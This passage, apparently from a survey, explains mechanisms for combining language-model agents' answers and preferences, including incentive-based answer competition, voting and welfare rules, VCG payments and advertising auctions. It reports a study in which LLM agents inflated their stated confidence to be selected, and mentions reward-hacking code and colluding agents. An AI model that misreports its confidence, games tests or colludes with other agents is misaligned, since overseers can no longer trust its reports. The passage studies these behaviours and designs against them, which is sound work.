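The rank score runs from +1 for first place to −1 for last, and an agent's confidence is the share of its own attempts that produced the answer it submitted. The agents shift towards answers that earn more over up to 20 rounds, and the principal selects the final answer. The models' weights don't change, and nobody needs to know the correct answer.

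Suppose an agent got 42 in ten of its 16 attempts and 36 in four. Submitting 42 earns 0.625 in first place and loses 0.625 in last place, while submitting 36 earns or loses only 0.25. The agent does best with an answer that it reaches consistently and that the principal also ranks highly. But if it expects to come last with either answer, perhaps because 42 is correct but the principal keeps rejecting it, the agent loses less by submitting 36, the answer it reached less often.

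Zhu and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the principal can do at least as well with several agents as with one that has the same total number of candidates. This is easiest to see when each agent submits its favourite. One agent with twelve candidates submits the one it likes best. If the twelve are split evenly among three identical agents, whichever agent has that candidate still submits it, so the principal receives it along with two others. Choosing among the three can't leave the principal worse off.

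The full proof also covers agents that take the ranking into account, and requires that an agent's preferences aren't negatively correlated with the principal's. In tests of this condition, the correlation was positive for 91% to 93% of problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and for 66% to 73% in GSM8K. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover agents whose goals conflict with the supervisor's, which is when a supervisor most needs protection. The proof also assumes agents of equal ability, because a much stronger agent with different aims could submit poor answers that are still better than anyone else's.

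The table gives accuracy in percent with Qwen2.5-7B as the principal and three other small models as agents. The majority vote picks the most common of 16 answers from one model. rStar is an existing method in which a second model checks the reasoning. GSM-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | rStar | Best single agent before competing | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 13.2 | 33.0 | 30.4 | 34.8 |
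| GSM8K | 62.8 | 57.1 | 60.2 | 64.3 |
| GSM-Hard | 24.1 | 22.8 | 23.9 | 24.6 |

ALIGN scores highest each time, beating the next best method by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The incentives seem to account for only part of this. Competing changed the individual agents' accuracy by −0.1 to +2.2 points. On GSM8K, where the best agent didn't improve, ALIGN's whole gain over that agent came from having three answers to choose from.

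The choice depends on the principal's judgement. With the older Llama 2 as principal, ALIGN scored 60.3% on 300 GSM8K questions, 10 points more than rStar. But one of its agents, Zephyr, had scored 60.7% before competing, so the owner could have used Zephyr alone, without the other two agents or the principal. The problem would be worse if the principal ranked programs by whether they passed a flawed test, because it would put the reward-hacking coder first and give the other agents an incentive to submit the same kind of code.

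## Combining agents that rightly want different things

The principal in ALIGN ranks answers to problems that have one correct solution. Some jobs have no single correct solution, because the agents represent different owners, or goals that one owner can't fully achieve together. Training these agents to agree would only hide the disagreement, so the owners need an aggregation rule, which is a procedure that turns several agents' preferences or outputs into one decision.

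Agents with different owners already deal with each other. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, report that more than 150 organizations have adopted Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google through which agents delegate tasks and negotiate. The protocol covers how agents exchange messages, but it doesn't make the result efficient or give agents an incentive to be honest. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, have since written a framework for the Australian government on agents that work across organizational boundaries.

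### Three rules and three winners

Suppose three agents score three plans for a job from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Speed agent | Completeness agent | Cost agent | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 7 | 15 | 49 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 150 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 4 | 17 | 120 |

If the agents vote on each pair of plans, A wins, because the speed and cost agents both rank it first. C has the highest sum, and B has the highest product. All three plans are on the Pareto frontier, so none is simply worse than another.

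The product comes from Nash, who in 1950 worked out from a few axioms what agreement two rational bargainers should reach. In full, the Nash product multiplies each agent's gain over what it would get without an agreement:

$$\prod_i (u_i - d_i),$$

where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s score for the plan and $d_i$ is its fallback. The table sets every fallback to 0. If the completeness agent could get a 4 on its own, it would refuse plan A, and C would beat B by 72 to 30. An agent with a good fallback therefore gets a plan closer to what it wants. *GTAlign* (2025) uses a welfare function of the same product type to balance a user's utility against a language model's.

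A practical advantage of the product is that it doesn't depend on the units of the scores. If the completeness agent halves all its scores, every product halves and B still wins. The sums for A, B and C become 14.5, 13.5 and 12, so the winner by sum changes from C to A. B has the highest sum only if the completeness agent's scores get a weight between 0.75 and 0.8.

### What Harsanyi's theorem supports

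The best-known argument for a weighted sum is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that each agent ranks gambles by their expected utility, that the group does the same, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every agent is. He proved that the group's utility must then be

$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i,$$

apart from a constant. If the group also prefers any change that helps some agent and hurts none, all the weights are positive.

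The Nash product breaks one of these assumptions. Tossing a coin between A and C gives the agents expected scores of 5, 5.5 and 5.5, whose product is 151.25. A group that applied the product to expected scores would choose the coin toss over B, even though it ranks B above both A and C. A group that maximizes expected utility would never prefer a coin toss between two plans to a plan it ranks above both.

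Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights, which decide the winner here. A seemingly neutral rescaling, in which each agent's best plan gets 1 and its worst gets 0, makes A the winner with a total of 2, ahead of B with 1.53 and C with 1. The scores must also reflect each agent's attitude to risk. The completeness agent's scores of 1, 5 and 10 for A, B and C mean that it's indifferent between B and a gamble with a 4/9 chance of C and a 5/9 chance of A. A language model's ratings of plans from 0 to 10 probably don't represent preferences between gambles like this.

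An owner can also reject the theorem's assumptions. An owner who thinks a coin toss between two lopsided plans is fairer than imposing either one doesn't rank gambles by expected utility. Hao and colleagues call the weighted sum a common choice but suggest other forms where fairness or risk matters.

### What Arrow's theorem excludes

Owners who don't trust the scores could use only the agents' rankings. Arrow showed in 1951 how little this can achieve with three or more options. No rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

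- If every agent prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the agents rank those two.
- No single agent always gets its way.

Majority voting meets all three conditions but can produce an inconsistent ranking. If one agent ranks the plans A, B, C, another B, C, A and the last C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

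In the table, the vote works because the plans lie on a line from fastest to most complete, and each agent likes plans less the further they are from its favourite. With an odd number of agents, there is then always a majority winner, and no agent gains by voting dishonestly. But plan A wins even though the completeness agent gives it a 1, because rankings don't record how strongly an agent prefers one plan to another.

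Arrow's theorem doesn't exclude the sum or the product, because both use scores. However, agents can exaggerate scores.

### Charging agents for their influence

When the scores are summed, the speed agent can gain by reporting 0 for C instead of its true value of 3. C's total then falls to 14 and B wins, which the speed agent values at 6. If it also reports 0 for B, A wins, which it values at 7.

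If every agent gives its favourite plan a 10 and the others a 0, A wins by 20 to 10, although its true total is the lowest. Adding the scores then only counts how many agents favour each plan. Albayaydh and Zhao note that, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, no reasonable rule for choosing among three or more options can guarantee that agents never gain by lying, unless it makes one agent a dictator. The theorem covers rules without payments.

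Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments remove the gain from lying. The agents report values $v_i$, the plan $x^*$ with the highest total wins, and each agent pays for what its presence costs the others:

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x^*).$$

Without the speed agent, the other two would choose C, which is worth 14 to them. The speed agent therefore pays only if it changes that choice.

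| Speed agent's report | Plan chosen | True value to it | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 for C | B | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 for B and C | A | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The completeness agent pays 7 because the other two agents get C, worth 7 to them, instead of A, worth 14. The completeness agent's net gain is 3, and the cost agent pays nothing.

An agent's net gain equals the total value of the chosen plan minus the highest total value the other agents could achieve without that agent. The agent can't influence the second term, so it gains most when the total value of the chosen plan is as high as possible, and an honest report achieves that. This net gain closely resembles the difference reward, except that the other agents choose a new plan when the agent is absent.

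The protection works only against an agent that lies on its own. If the speed and cost agents both report 10 for A and 0 for the rest, A would still win if either agent's report were removed, so neither pays anything and each gets its favourite. Two agents that secretly belong to one owner could easily do this.

VCG also leaves a surplus of the 7 points it collected. Hao and colleagues list budget balance, meaning payments that add up to zero, as a common requirement for such rules. Returning the 7 points to the agents can give them a reason to lie again, unless each agent's refund is independent of its own report.

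### What agents could pay with

Owners from different companies can pay money. Inside one company, an agent could instead give up part of its compute budget, its place in a queue, or credits it could otherwise spend on later decisions.

Using compute as the currency can cause a problem, because a payment can reduce the value of the plan itself. If one point equals 1,000 tokens, the completeness agent pays 7,000 tokens for plan C, which is then worth less if the agent needs those tokens to carry it out. The VCG proof doesn't cover this case, because it subtracts the payment from a fixed value. Using credits for later decisions avoids that problem, but an agent that has spent all its credits has no say in later decisions, even important ones.

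Payments are worth the trouble only when an agent has information about a plan's value that the owner can't check.

### Auctioning a text one token at a time

A choice among three plans is small. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, designed an auction for a much larger one, in which several advertisers' language models write a single advertisement. A token is a word or part of a word, and the auction builds the text one token at a time:

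1. Each advertiser submits a bid, which is a single number.
2. The auctioneer gives the text so far to every advertiser's model, and each model returns a probability for every possible next token.
3. The auctioneer averages these probabilities, weighting each model by its bid, and draws the next token at random from the result.
4. The auctioneer charges the advertisers for that token, adds it to the text and goes back to step 2 until the text is complete.

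Suppose an airline's model gives "Alpha" a probability of 80% and "Beta" 20%, while a resort's model gives them 10% and 90%. The resort bids 1. If the airline bids 0, the probability of "Alpha" is 10%. It rises to 45% if the airline bids 1 and to 62.5% if it bids 3.

Dütting and colleagues call a rule monotone if a higher bid from an advertiser always moves the probabilities towards what that advertiser wants. They assume very little about what advertisers want. An advertiser prefers one set of probabilities to another if, for every token, the first set's probability is at least as close to the one the advertiser wants and differs from it in the same direction as the second's. An advertiser that wants probabilities of 60% and 40% for two tokens therefore prefers 70% and 30% to 80% and 20%. The assumption doesn't determine whether it prefers 50% and 50% to 80% and 20%.

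The weighted average is monotone, but the main alternative, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities, is not. Suppose both models give one token 50% and disagree only about two others, which one model gives 40% and 10% and the other gives 10% and 40%. With equal bids, the logarithmic rule gives the first token 56%, so a bidder that raises its bid from zero to match the other's moves that token away from the 50% that both models give it. The logarithmic rule works more like the Nash product, because one model can almost veto a token by giving it a probability near zero.

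### Paying the lowest bid that changes the token

In an ordinary second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Dütting and colleagues apply this rule to each token. In the example, the auctioneer could draw a random number between 0 and 1 and write "Alpha" if the number is no higher than the combined probability.

| Random number | Token if the airline bids 0 | Token if it bids 3 | Airline pays |
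|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Alpha | Alpha | 0 |
| 0.45 | Beta | Alpha | 1 |
| 0.70 | Beta | Beta | 0 |

In the middle row, a bid of 1 would have been just enough to change the token, so the airline pays 1. It never pays for a token that would have appeared anyway. On average, agent $i$ pays

$$z_i(b_i) = \frac12 \int_0^{b_i} \bigl(\lVert q(b') - p_i\rVert_1 - \lVert q(b_i) - p_i\rVert_1\bigr)\,db',$$

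where $b_i$ is its bid, $p_i$ its own model's probabilities and $q(b)$ the combined probabilities when it bids $b$. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens. With a bid of 3, the airline pays about 0.445 per token. (The published formula has the two distances in the opposite order, which would make the payment negative.)

Dütting and colleagues prove two main results. First, suppose an advertiser pays more exactly when it gets better probabilities, and other advertisers' bids never change which of its own bids is better for it. Any auction that meets these two modest requirements is equivalent, after relabelling the bids, to one with a monotone rule. Second, every monotone rule allows second-price payments, because the auctioneer can always arrange the random draw so that raising a bid changes the token at most once.

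They don't prove that honest bidding is always best, so Hao and colleagues go too far in describing the auction as designed to ensure truthful reporting. If an advertiser values every shift of probability towards its own model equally, its best choice is to bid that value. But it presumably values a shift towards its brand name more than one towards "the", and it can make only one bid for both.

The auctioneer also has to trust advertisers to submit their true models. Dütting and colleagues think it implausible that an advertiser could benefit from misrepresenting its model. In the small example, though, an airline that submits a model giving "Alpha" a probability of 100% raises the combined probability of "Alpha" from 62.5% to 77.5% without changing its bid.

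They demonstrated the auction with a modified version of Google's Bard model and invented brands. For an airline and a resort in Hawaii, the weighted average produced advertisements that named both brands when the airline's share of the bids was between 40% and 75%. The logarithmic rule did so only at 45% and 50%. For two competing hotels, Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort, the text mostly named one or the other. Near equal bids, however, the weighted average, which is taken token by token, mixed up their names and produced "Gamma Resort" and "Beta Hotel", which neither advertiser would want.

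### Bidding on whole replies

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, object to auctioning a reply token by token. They argue that an advertiser can pay for most of a sentence about cheap flights and then lose the bidding for the token that would have named it, and that a later "not" can reverse the meaning of words the advertiser has already bought. Their auction, MOSAIC, therefore works with complete replies.

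The platform generates several candidate replies to a user's question, and each advertiser scores all of them. The platform then picks one at random, with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y)}\,\exp\Bigl(\frac1\tau\sum_i r_i(y)\Bigr).$$

Here $r_i(y)$ is advertiser $i$'s score for reply $y$, $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the model that wrote the candidates, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an ordinary model that represents the user's interest in a helpful answer. A larger $\tau$ gives the advertisers less influence.

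If the three plans were candidate replies with the same first factor, C would have a 67% chance, B 24% and A 9% at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 5$, the chances would be 40% for C, 33% for B and 27% for A.

VCG payments don't work here because they require the platform to find the best possible reply. If it finds only a good one, advertisers may gain by scoring dishonestly. Soumalias and colleagues use a different payment formula and prove that honest scoring is each advertiser's best choice in expectation, whatever the others do and however few candidates there are. An extra charge ensures that an advertiser gains nothing by taking part if it values every candidate at zero. With this charge, the correlation between what advertisers gained overall and how much they valued the replies rose from 0.4 to 0.8.

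They can't guarantee that every advertiser benefits. A bidder that skips an ordinary auction loses nothing, but here the platform may publish a reply that hurts an advertiser whether or not it takes part.

The test of MOSAIC used Llama 2 and 50 questions, each with two invented advertisers and 25 random seeds. Candidate replies came closer to the ideal distribution when the model's prompt described the advertisers. Four candidates written with these descriptions were better than 20 written without them. The procedure took about as much compute as five ordinary queries. But software calculated the advertisers' scores directly from their models, so the advertisers had no chance to lie. The experiment is therefore evidence about the replies and the revenue, but only the proof supports the claim about honesty.

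### Whether language models report honestly

Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 VCG auctions for a single item with each of two language models. The item went to the right bidder every time. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other usually came close but was exact in only one. Small errors apparently did no harm in such a simple auction. A harder task, fair division among three parties, succeeded in only 4.2% of attempts and gave no usable results.

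*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that VCG fails in principle for language models because their preferences depend on the prompt. This seems too strong, since the standard proof covers any values an agent may have, as long as they don't change between the report and the outcome. If one prompt elicits the report and a different prompt governs how the agent values the outcome, the proof doesn't apply. Owners should therefore keep the agent's objective fixed over that period.

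In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic decision, in which six agents each reported how likely their contribution was to be relevant and a coordinator selected the two with the highest reports. They fixed each agent's work and initial confidence before telling it about any payoff. When selection earned a reward, the agents raised their reported confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Adding a score for accurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

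An accuracy score alone doesn't stop agents from exaggerating, because it penalizes small exaggerations very little. In the paper's set-up, overstating by $d$ lowers an agent's reward by $\eta d^2$ on average, where $\eta$ is the weight on accuracy. If that weight is 1 and being selected adds 0.2, an agent gains from any overstatement below about 0.45 that gets it selected.

Zhou and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one deducts the value of being selected, leaving only the accuracy score. Their own mechanism adds a VCG charge and a payment for contributions that turn out to be relevant. It checks only a random sample of contributions and scales up the results to account for the rest. The agents had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of every possible report, but they still chose what to report.

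| Rule | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Selections that match honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score only | 75.3% | not reported here |
| Value of selection deducted | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| VCG charge added | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Most of the improvement came from deducting the value of selection. The VCG charge nearly doubled the penalty for a lie that changes the selection, but the simpler rule selected the right agents more often. Under the accuracy score alone, more agents crossed the cutoff with the tool than without it. The two tests may not cover the same cases, but it makes sense that agents exploit a bad rule more often when they can calculate what they would gain.

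Both remedies require the platform to estimate correctly how much an agent gains from being selected. The platform can do this when it gives the reward itself, but it is much harder when an outside owner profits from having its agent chosen.

### Setting limits instead of weights

Owners who can't agree on weights may still agree on what is unacceptable. A 2026 proposal, *Assessing Sovereignty in Multi-Agent Collaborations*, recommends evaluating systems of language-model agents by constrained multi-objective optimization. Its concern is agents that act for organizations, with private incentives, shared objectives and operational limits all at once. The method keeps the objectives separate and looks for

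$$\max_x\,\bigl(u_1(x), \dots, u_m(x)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_k(x) \ge c_k \text{ for every } k,$$

where each $g_k$ is something the owners want to protect and $c_k$ is the lowest level they accept.

In the three-plan example, requiring at least 4 for completeness excludes A, and requiring at least 5 for speed excludes C, so B remains. Lowering the speed minimum to 3 would leave both B and C, and somebody would still have to choose. Raising the completeness minimum to 6 with the speed minimum at 5 would leave no plan. Minimums are easier to explain than weights, but they can conflict too, and a plan just below one counts as worthless.

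The proposal uses Pareto dominance and the hypervolume indicator to compare whole systems. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) defines hypervolume as the volume between a set of results and a reference point worse than all of them, counting overlaps once. With the reference point at zero, plan B alone has a hypervolume of 150, the same as its Nash product. A system that can offer B and C scores 210, and one with all three plans scores 229. A system therefore scores higher if it offers a range of good trade-offs, but the score doesn't determine which one the owners should take. It also depends on the reference point, just as the Nash product depends on the fallbacks.

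The proposal illustrates these measures in CAMEL, an environment where language models talk to each other in assigned roles, and reports that the measures reveal behaviour that single scores do not show.

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Constrained Multi-Objective Container Placement* (2026) uses limits to decide which servers in a data centre should run which packaged programs. One agent argues for low power consumption and another for affinity (keeping related programs together). A third agent settles the debate within a set tolerance. All of them choose from a list that software has already filtered for hard constraints, so no argument can lead to a forbidden placement. The paper also proves a bound, based on the tolerance, on how much more power the result can use than a method that always picks the lowest-power option. An affinity agent that exaggerates can therefore waste only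 a limited amount of power, and the owner doesn't need its honest score or a payment to enforce this limit.
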